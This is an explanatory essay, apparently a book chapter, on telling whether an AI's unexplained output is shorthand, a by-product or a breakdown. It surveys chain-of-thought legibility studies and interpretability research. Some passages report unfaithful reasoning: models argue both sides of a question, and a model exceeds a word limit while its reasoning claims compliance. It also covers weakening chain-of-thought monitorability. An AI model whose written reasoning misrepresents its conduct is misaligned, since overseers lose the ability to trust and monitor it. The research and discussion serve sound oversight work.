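An unreadable passage might be a private shorthand that helps the model reach its answer, a harmless by-product that plays no part in the answer, or nonsense produced because the model has broken down. People can test these explanations without translating the passage, by changing the text and checking whether the model's answers change.

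| Reading | If someone deletes the passage | If someone swaps in a passage from another question | Answers that follow the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private shorthand | Worse answers | Worse answers | Right about as often as usual, or more |
| Harmless by-product | No change | No change | Right about as often as usual |
| Breakdown | No change, or better answers | Little change | Wrong more often than usual |

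Deletion alone can be misleading. A model does some computation for each piece of text it writes, so writing more may help it even if the words don't matter. In that case, deleting the passage would make the answer worse, but replacing it with another of the same length would not. The last column can also be misleading, because hard questions could cause both garbled text and wrong answers.

These tests weaken the case for the third answer to unexplained responses. Davidson's interpreter could not find a mistake in a text she couldn't translate. But if deleting a text makes a model's answers worse, the text was useful, whether or not anyone can say what it meant.

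### How Sullivan and Koller define drift

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E<sub>*x*</sub> [ Σ<sub>*z*,*y*</sub> *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) · ln( *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*) ) ]

where

- *x* is a question, and E<sub>*x*</sub> is an average over the questions people ask.
- *z* is a piece of written reasoning and *y* is an answer.
- *P*(*z*, *y* | *x*) is the probability that a person would write that reasoning and answer.
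- π(*z*, *y* | *x*) is the probability that the model would.

Drift is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows when the model rarely writes things that people write often. Suppose people give two solutions to a problem equally often. A model that gives one 99% of the time has a drift of about 1.6. If it gives the other only once in a million attempts, this rises to about 6.2. Nobody can calculate *P* for real language, so Sullivan and Koller use the definition only in proofs.

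The first result is a proof that reward training puts no limit on drift. The proof uses a model that always gives the best answer, but first writes the reasoning that people would be least likely to write. Blending more of this model into the original never lowers the reward below its starting level, while the drift grows without limit.

A model trained on examples can provably move only a limited distance from ordinary human language, assuming it never matches its examples less closely than it did at the start. The limit exists because the examples are themselves a fixed distance from ordinary human language.

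These theorems concern what each kind of training allows, and Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular model trained on examples could drift further than one trained on rewards. They hypothesise that, in practice, drift mostly happens when a model has to discover something new. If the model already has a skill, reward training can make it use that skill more reliably, which they call *behaviour sharpening*.

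### Thirty training runs on school arithmetic

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The models were Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Each went through both kinds of training five times with different random starting conditions, for a total of 30 runs.

The researchers estimated drift by measuring legibility. They cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave the shortened versions to three other small models. These models had to guess the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the first model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

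In the table, a negative difference means the reward-trained text was less legible than the example-trained text. In the last column, the readers were other runs of the same model with the same kind of training.

| Model | Solved before training | Solved after reward training | Solved after training on examples | Difference in legibility to other models | Difference in legibility between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
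| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Qwen had much less to learn than Llama and Gemma. Before training, all three models tended to answer a question and then invent and answer more. The scoring program counted only the last answer, so Qwen could get most of its improvement by learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and their reward-trained text became harder to follow, as the hypothesis predicts.

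Reward training left Llama and Gemma less accurate than training on examples did, and less accurate models might write more confusing text. So Sullivan and Koller also compared versions with similar accuracy. The differences hardly changed, at −0.28 for Llama, −0.18 for Gemma and 0.01 for Qwen.

The drift was still slight, and a person can follow both of these solutions. A reward-trained Llama was asked how many jewels Siobhan has if she has 2 fewer than Aaron's 25, and it wrote "2 - 25 = 23". The equation is wrong, but 23 is the right answer, and the numbers are in the same order as in the words "2 fewer than Aaron". In another problem, Llama called a groomer's $100 charge for grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog".

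Scores on the guessing test depend on where the answer appears in a text as well as on the language. A text that gives away its answer halfway through will score well even if the rest is nonsense, while a perfectly clear text will score badly if it saves the answer for the last line. The example-trained models also learned from solutions that people had written, which may be closer to what the readers had seen in their own training. With only three models and one collection of problems, the contrast between Qwen and the others could also have other causes.

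The last column suggests that separate runs of Llama, and of Gemma, drifted in different directions. If the same happens in larger models, a developer couldn't count on one AI system to read another's notes, even if both had the same training. But the example-trained runs could unsurprisingly follow each other's reasoning, since they had all imitated the same solutions.

Sullivan and Koller also checked whether the models used what they wrote. They replaced each chain of thought with one of similar length from a different question, then measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell. In the reward-trained runs, it fell by roughly 0.9 for Qwen, 0.6 for Llama and 0.4 for Gemma. These models clearly relied on their text, but not necessarily on its odd wording, since the replacement also contained the wrong numbers. Rewriting the same sums in plain English would be a better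 test of the wording.

### Does limiting drift limit reward?

Sullivan and Koller's most worrying claim is that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance. They base it on a third theorem, which is that for any limit on drift, a model with a looser limit can earn a higher expected reward.

The proof relies on people sometimes giving answers other than the one most likely to be correct. To earn the most reward possible, a model must never give those other answers, which makes its drift infinite under the definition. Blending a little of this perfect model into the best model within a given drift limit raises the reward, so the blend must lie outside the limit.

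A model's drift can increase while its reasoning stays readable, because the definition counts a change in the answers as drift. Suppose 60% of people get a question right. A model could copy their reasoning word for word 99% of the time, and copy the people who got it wrong the other 1%. Every sentence would be something a person might write, but the model's drift would be about 1.2. If it copied the people who got it right 99.9% of the time, its drift would be about 2.1, and this figure rises without limit as the model approaches 100%.

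Conversely, a model that wrote like a person half the time and produced gibberish the other half would have a drift of at most ln 2, or about 0.7. That is less than the drift of the accurate model that writes plain English.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They point out that most human reasoning about a very hard problem is wrong, so if a model kept writing that reasoning and followed it with correct answers, the words would lose their usual meaning. They are right, but the model could write correct reasoning in ordinary language instead. Mathematicians were eventually able to explain the strategy of even the Navier–Stokes proof, which nobody had thought of before and hardly anyone could read at first.

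Some practical evidence for a trade-off comes from DeepSeek's R1-Zero model. According to Sullivan and Koller, the model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and its developers found that penalizing this made the text easier to read but lowered performance. The example is not ideal, because bilingual people mix languages too, and Sullivan and Koller doubt that the model's mixing is really drift. They have not yet tested the trade-off themselves. It may well exist for some tasks, but their theorem doesn't establish its size or that it has anything to do with legibility.

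### Training on reasoning from the wrong problem

Sullivan and Koller's models needed their own text, but research by Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University suggests that the text's meaning may matter much less than having it. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid.

Some of the models learned from examples that included the steps of a standard search method called A\*. For each square *n* that it considers, A\* adds the number of steps taken so far, *g*(*n*), to an estimate of the number remaining, *h*(*n*). It then explores the square with the lowest total,

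*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*).

Because the method is exact, a program can check whether a model's written steps follow it, which is rarely possible with reasoning in English.

The researchers then shuffled the examples so that each maze kept its correct path but came with the search steps from a different maze. The table shows how many new mazes the models solved, both of the type they had trained on and of a type neither group had seen, caves generated by a random walk.

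| Training mazes | Search steps in the examples | Familiar type solved | Caves solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | From another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| With loops allowed | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| With loops allowed | From another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on the wrong steps did better in every comparison here, even though the steps they wrote before a correct path never formed a valid search. Writing the steps still helped a lot, since models trained on paths alone solved only 10% of the familiar mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more than correctness. In a smaller experiment, shuffling a few of the examples lowered accuracy, but shuffling all of them restored it.

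Reward training also improved a model's answers without improving its reasoning. The model that had learned correct steps for mazes with loops improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on those mazes, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

This result seems to conflict with Sullivan and Koller's swapping test, where text from the wrong question made models perform much worse, but the researchers made the swaps at different times. Valmeekam and colleagues swapped the text before training, so their models could learn to find paths without relying on the content of the steps. Sullivan and Koller swapped it after training, when their models had already learned to use the text. So the maze experiment shows that a model can do without meaningful reasoning, but not that other models do.

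The shuffled steps were also readable. They clearly described a search through a different maze, so someone who read them without seeing the actual maze would have noticed nothing wrong. The checking program counted a whole search as invalid if it contained one illegal step, so a model's steps could have failed the check and still contained some useful information.

In the same research, a model trained on mazes without loops broke down when the group gave it 100 trivial problems with no maze to get through. It solved only five, and in many cases it kept writing search steps until it passed its limit of 32,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) without reaching an answer. The problems looked nothing like the ones it had learned from.

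### Readable reasoning that is only for show

A clear chain of thought can be just as unnecessary. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which write their reasoning in ordinary English. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mainly tests recall of facts, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

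In a version of the deletion test, the researchers interrupted the models at different points and made them answer immediately. They also gave the text up to that point to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether the first model had settled on an answer. If the interrupted model already gave its final answer but Gemini found no sign of one in the text, the remaining text was probably *performative*, meaning that it looked like reasoning but didn't contribute to the answer.

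They then compared how quickly the two kinds of guess improved as the text went on. A gap near 0 means the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the model reached it. For R1, the gap was 0.505 on the recall questions and 0.010 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.334 and 0.185, so even on the harder science questions it may have written some of its reasoning after it had already reached its answer.

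When someone asked R1 what "New World Order" meant, for example, it went through all four options three times. A separate program that read the model's internal activity could predict its final answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything. By stopping the model once the program's confidence was high enough, the researchers could cut the text by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

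Some of the reasoning was probably genuine. On a question about Python 3, R1 first leaned towards the answer that is right for Python 2. Then it wrote about the difference between the versions, and its predicted answer changed at about the same time. Reconsiderations like this, backtracking and sudden realisations were about half as common in responses where the internal prediction was confident throughout.

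Readable reasoning can also mislead. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports that models sometimes answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", giving a plausible argument each time. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), a faulty reward taught models to exceed a word limit, but in their reasoning the models still mostly discussed how to stay within it.

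So a reader who can follow every word of a model's reasoning may understand no more about how the model reached its answer than someone reading the GPT-5 sample, who can at least tell that something is missing.

### How developers measure legibility

There is no standard test of legibility. One method is to check whether another model can use the text, as Sullivan and Koller did. They based their test partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), which studies whether weaker models can follow the reasoning of stronger ones. The other method is to have a person, or more often a language model, grade the text.

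*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends grading a model's written reasoning from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), based on whether a person who knows the language could follow it without outside help. A language model would do the grading, after researchers had checked its grades against people's. According to the paper's audit, Google DeepMind already reports legibility in roughly this way. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish evidence about legibility, but the three companies define and measure it differently, so outsiders can't easily compare their models.

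A good grade for legibility doesn't guarantee that people can supervise a model by reading its reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as calling its Gemini 4 Argon model "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, even though its reasoning remains legible. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its chain of thought. It also said that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and improving the text wouldn't help people monitor those.

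Davies and Bearman recommend testing whether a model uses its written reasoning by altering the text and seeing whether performance drops. They also suggest paraphrasing the text, which is the most direct test for a private shorthand. If the model does worse after someone rewords its reasoning without changing the apparent meaning, the exact words must have carried something that an ordinary reader would miss. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer publishes a full set of such tests.

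OpenAI has also published excerpts of reasoning from one case of agent misbehaviour, with plain-language interpretations beside them. The best test of an interpretation like this is whether it helps people predict what the agents did next.

### Which reading fits which text

When the text is only mildly odd, the model most likely uses what it writes. Sullivan and Koller's models were much worse at reproducing their answers when given the wrong text. Calling such text "private shorthand" is an exaggeration, since it is mostly clumsy English with a few words used in unusual ways, and a patient reader can usually work out what it means.

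Long reasoning about an easy question is more likely to be a by-product that doesn't affect the answer, even if it is readable. On hard questions, the text more often contributes to the answer, so there is more reason to suspect that an unreadable passage contains something important. Breakdown is most plausible when the problem is unlike anything in training and the text runs on without reaching an answer.

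The GPT-5 sample could fit any of the three. Its last line is a normal introduction to the next step, so the model had not failed completely. Sullivan and Koller also cite work by Zhu and colleagues, who had language models compress passages into a form that people couldn't read but that worked about as well as the original for the models. This shows that such a shorthand is possible, but "Ear illusions" may still mean nothing.

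Someone with access to the model could delete the garbled lines, or replace them with garbled lines from another task, and see whether the code that followed got worse. Outsiders usually can't do this, because companies tend to keep the raw reasoning of their best models private. Davies and Bearman want companies to share it with qualified evaluators.

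## What looking inside the system can and cannot settle

Deep Blue's engineers could explain its rook move because they knew the program well enough to find the bug. If people understood every AI system that well, they could tell whether an unexplained response came from a malfunction like Deep Blue's, a shortcut like the skin-tumour classifier's reliance on rulers, or a sound method that nobody had thought of.

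Anyone who has a copy of a neural network can read every number in it and repeat every calculation. The computer scientist Robin Hill, in a post for Communications of the ACM, calls deep learning "a complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box". But people still lack a description of the calculations in terms they understand. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to provide one, by explaining a network's behaviour through the computations inside it.

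### How researchers test a mechanism

Researchers usually look for features and circuits. A *feature* is something the network represents internally, such as whether a passage is in French. A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that is enough to produce a particular behaviour.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple behaviour in which a model reads A B C D, then some other text, then A B C, and has to continue with D. A researcher can use *activation patching* to find out which components do the copying. She runs the model on the original text and stores its internal numbers, then does the same with an altered text, for example one with K in place of the first D, so that the right continuation is K. In a third run, she uses one of the two texts but replaces one component's numbers with those stored from the other. If the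 original numbers restore the answer D in the altered text, that component carries enough information to produce it. If the altered numbers stop the model from answering D in the original text, the model was relying on that component.

A search could still find a circuit that passes such a test by chance, so *MechRL* (2026) proposes three further checks. The circuit should contain the components that people had identified by hand, removing it should destroy the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size should not work as well.

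### Reading words that a model doesn't write

In July 2026 Anthropic published a good example of what interventions can establish, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model has a long list of numbers for each token it reads or writes. Each layer of the network updates the list, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. The researchers calculated how a small change to the list at one layer affects the final lists, averaged over a thousand prompts:

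*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E [ ∂*h*<sub>final, *t′*</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> ]

where

- *h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub> is the list at layer ℓ for the token at position *t*.
- *h*<sub>final, *t′*</sub> is the final list for the same token or a later one.
- E is the average over positions and prompts.

The researchers' method, the *Jacobian lens*, multiplies a list by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and converts the result into words in the model's usual way. This gives a ranking of the words that the list tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

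In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in the early layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, it showed the rest of "crookedly". The model was doing the calculation, although nothing in its output showed this.

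The lens might only have picked up words that accompanied the computation without affecting the answer, so the researchers tested whether changing those words inside the model changed its output. They asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer component of its internal numbers for the rugby component and changed nothing else, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

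They then recorded each concept's representation in a different way and split it into the part the lens could read and the remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 6% or 7% of the variation in the representation. Swapping that part put the new word in the top five in 59% of trials, while an equally large change to the remainder did so in 5%.

The method also helped explain a puzzling response. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, then began its reply with a claim to have detected one. The most likely next word was "elephant". The lens showed that "elephant" was already prominent while the model read the prompt. When the researchers inserted "lightning" at that stage instead, the model usually reported lightning. So "elephant" probably came from the model's own state while it read the prompt, but this doesn't explain why the word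 was "elephant" rather than something else.

These are Anthropic's results on its own models, though people can also examine readings from openly available models. The researchers describe the lens as imperfect. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Its readings are also always words from the model's vocabulary, so if a model had a concept with no human name, the lens could at best show familiar words near it.

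### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one mechanism can pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network so small that they could try every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

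There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Both always give the right answer, but through different steps.

The team tried the two main strategies for finding which steps a network uses. In the first, they looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, then labelled each neuron with a logical step that fitted its activity. They found 85 perfect circuits, each of which could be consistently labelled in an average of 535.8 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in all.

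In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, and checked that both always gave the same result. They tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, because they differed in the steps or in which neurons carried them out.

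The problem grew with network size. When the team trained networks on various logical functions, the median number of explanations from the first strategy rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging because large models learn many tasks.

This is another case of non-identifiability. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't determine what an agent wants from its behaviour alone, and Méloux and colleagues found that even complete access to a network may not reveal how it works. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, and Méloux and colleagues ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

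Rival explanations matter less when the goal is only to sort a response into one of the three classes. The network computes XOR correctly under all 45,543 explanations. If every plausible circuit in the tumour classifier depended on the ruler, the classifier's answer would be a shortcut whichever circuit was the right one. Sorting is harder when one circuit uses the ruler, another uses the edge of the tumour, and each is enough to produce the answer alone.

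*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this *overdetermination* and recommends more targeted interventions. Suppose a lamp has two separate wires, either of which can keep it lit. A test of what is sufficient would then support two different explanations. Cutting one wire leaves the lamp lit, which might suggest that the wire was irrelevant. To discover both routes, someone would have to cut each wire separately and then both together. Networks often have such backup routes. For the tumour classifier, researchers could disable each circuit separately and then both together, or simply photograph the same tumour with and without a ruler.

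### Whether the problem persists in larger models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from their toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Later work suggests it persists, though it may be less serious than the counts make it seem.

Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for the copying circuit in five openly available Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They found 75 circuits using words of different frequencies. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found only with words of one frequency generally helped with the others too. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. They conclude that the search probably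 picks one of many equivalent descriptions of a single computation.

They trained small networks on a task with two rules, confirmed that some of the networks used different components for each rule, and found that their method detected the difference. But they studied only copying in detail, with a smaller check on grammar.

Other results are less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour almost equally well. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative groups of neurons were common when a language model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. That is inconvenient if people are especially likely to want explanations for low-confidence answers.

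### Meaningful-looking features in untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this experiment and argues that methods for explaining AI produce similar illusions.

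One of the best examples uses *sparse autoencoders*. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more features than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these features. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a combination of a few of these patterns. Another language model is then given passages in which a pattern is active and describes what they have in common. Researchers score the description by checking whether it helps a language model recognise where the pattern is active in other text.

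Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models and to copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In most of their tests, the dictionary had 64 times as many patterns as the original list had numbers, and 32 patterns were active at a time. The random copies had learned nothing about language, yet in many settings the descriptions of their patterns scored about as well as those for the trained models. The gap between trained and random scores was clearer in the smallest models.

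A likely reason is that the text already contains structure, which a random network can preserve. Suppose the input *x* combines a set of features *z*, so that *x* = *Dz* for some matrix *D*. Multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*,

which is still a combination of the same features. If the word "elephant" always enters as the same list of numbers, a random network will scramble it in a consistent way, and the autoencoder can learn a pattern for "elephant". In a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word with fresh noise every time it appeared, and the descriptions scored little better than chance. They leave open whether random networks only preserve the structure or also strengthen it.

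The finding makes it harder to infer a mechanism from a neat description. A pattern for "elephant" may reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned to do. But Heap and colleagues explicitly say they aren't claiming that autoencoders fail to find real features in trained models. They also measured whether each pattern responded to many different tokens or only a few. In the trained models, patterns in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features. In the random models, patterns mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

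One remedy is to also run every analysis on an untrained copy of the network and count only what the trained network adds. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that this comparison removed some false discoveries made with *probes*, simple programs that try to predict a fact from a network's internal numbers, and substantially shrank other effects. However, the paper calls the comparison a low bar.

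Interventions set a higher standard of evidence. A pattern for "elephant" in a random network can't be part of a sensible answer about elephants, because the network doesn't give sensible answers. The swap from soccer to rugby is more convincing because it changed the model's answer in the way the researchers had predicted. Even so, some methods of matching algorithms to networks can find a match in a random network, and all of Méloux's rival explanations had passed demanding tests. An intervention is most informative when the competing explanations predict different results.

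### New words for machine concepts

People may find a real mechanism and still have no word for what it does. Hill asks why anyone would expect an image classifier to contain a node for "wet nose" just because people mention wet noses when they describe dogs. People once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and they would have been wrong to expect a machine to use those categories.

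Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for machine concepts, and for human concepts they want to teach machines. They suggest that AlphaGo may have chosen move 37 because of a general pattern that players still don't understand. A new word would also remind people that a machine's category may differ from the human one. This is easy to forget with a name like "sentiment neuron", which researchers gave to a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative.

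One objection is that a longer description in ordinary language would do. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may always be possible, but say it could be very cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time you mention one. Their proposal therefore doesn't depend on the claim that some concepts are beyond human understanding. They also accept that having a word for something is different from understanding it.

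Researchers created new words by adding them to a model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent them. One of these words stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's Gemma model usually picks 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses have only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Adding the new word to the prompt made the guesses much more varied.

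That experiment taught a machine a human concept. To try the reverse, teaching people a machine's concept, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on answers that Gemma had rated highly. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the request was for "extremely" good answers in this sense and 3.2 when it was for "extremely not" good ones. The second request could produce a refusal. Gemma often rated refusals poorly, which people could learn without a new word.

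Later that year, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the word moved Gemma 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. Gemma could also describe the words in English without being trained to. To test the descriptions, the team put them in the prompt in place of the words. Longer descriptions had 83% of the intended effect on average, and the best one-word synonyms had 39%.

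This test shows whether a description changes the model's answers in the intended way, not whether the description is accurate. The longer description for wrong answers had 127% of the intended effect, so it made the answers worse than the training examples. The seven concepts were also familiar to people. The team trained another word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability. That is closer to a machine concept, but a person can describe it in a sentence too.

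### A procedure for an unexplained response

The tests in the table start with the easiest to run. The first four need only the ability to question the system and someone who can judge the answers. The last needs access to the system's internals, and the earlier results help researchers decide what to look for there.

| Step | Result | What it would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | The response changes | Possibly a slip, unless many different answers would be good |
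| | The response stays the same | Probably not a slip, but it could be a consistent mistake |
| Vary details that shouldn't matter | The response changes | A shortcut that depends on those details |
| | The response stays the same | Some evidence of a general method |
| Score the response and others like it | They do well | The response is probably good, whatever the reason |
| | They do badly | The response is probably a mistake |
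| Ask for a simpler version or a lesson | People do better on new cases | There is a reason, and people can learn it |
| | People do no better | There may be no reason, or it may be too hard to teach |
| Change a suspected mechanism | The response changes as predicted | Good evidence for that mechanism |
| | Nothing happens | The wrong mechanism, or a backup route |

An explanation from the system isn't enough for the fourth step, because a model can write a plausible one that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. People need to apply what they learn to new problems, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves.

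For example, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a new word on one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, it listed "lack", which doesn't normally mean "brief", among them.

The first step would be to ask for the list many more times. If "lack" appeared only once in a hundred lists, it would look like a slip. The researchers skipped this step. They added "Give me a lack answer" to a variety of questions and counted the sentences in the replies, which covers the second and third steps. Gemma's average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the new word, the median fell from 37 to 4. "Lack" was therefore probably not a slip. It was a loose synonym, though, because the training answers averaged 1.2 sentences. Testing unrelated words would help show whether any strange request makes these models brief.

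For the fourth step, a person can look at examples. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma wrote, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." After reading a few answers like that, most people could probably predict the style of the next. The examples also suggest that the models interpret a "lack answer" as one that lacks detail. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, meaning one that works for machines but seems unrelated to human readers. If the models are interpreting it this way, the connection may also make sense to people.

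The last step would test this explanation. If it is right, "missing" and "incomplete" should also shorten the answers, and Gemma's representations of all three words should partly overlap. Researchers could remove the shared part and see whether the long answers returned, then compare this with removing a random part of the same size. If only removing the shared part restored the long answers, Gemma's response to "lack" would be a slightly odd use of an ordinary meaning. If neither removal did, the researchers would have to check whether other parts of the model were shortening the answers instead before concluding that Gemma links "lack" to brevity in a way that people don't.
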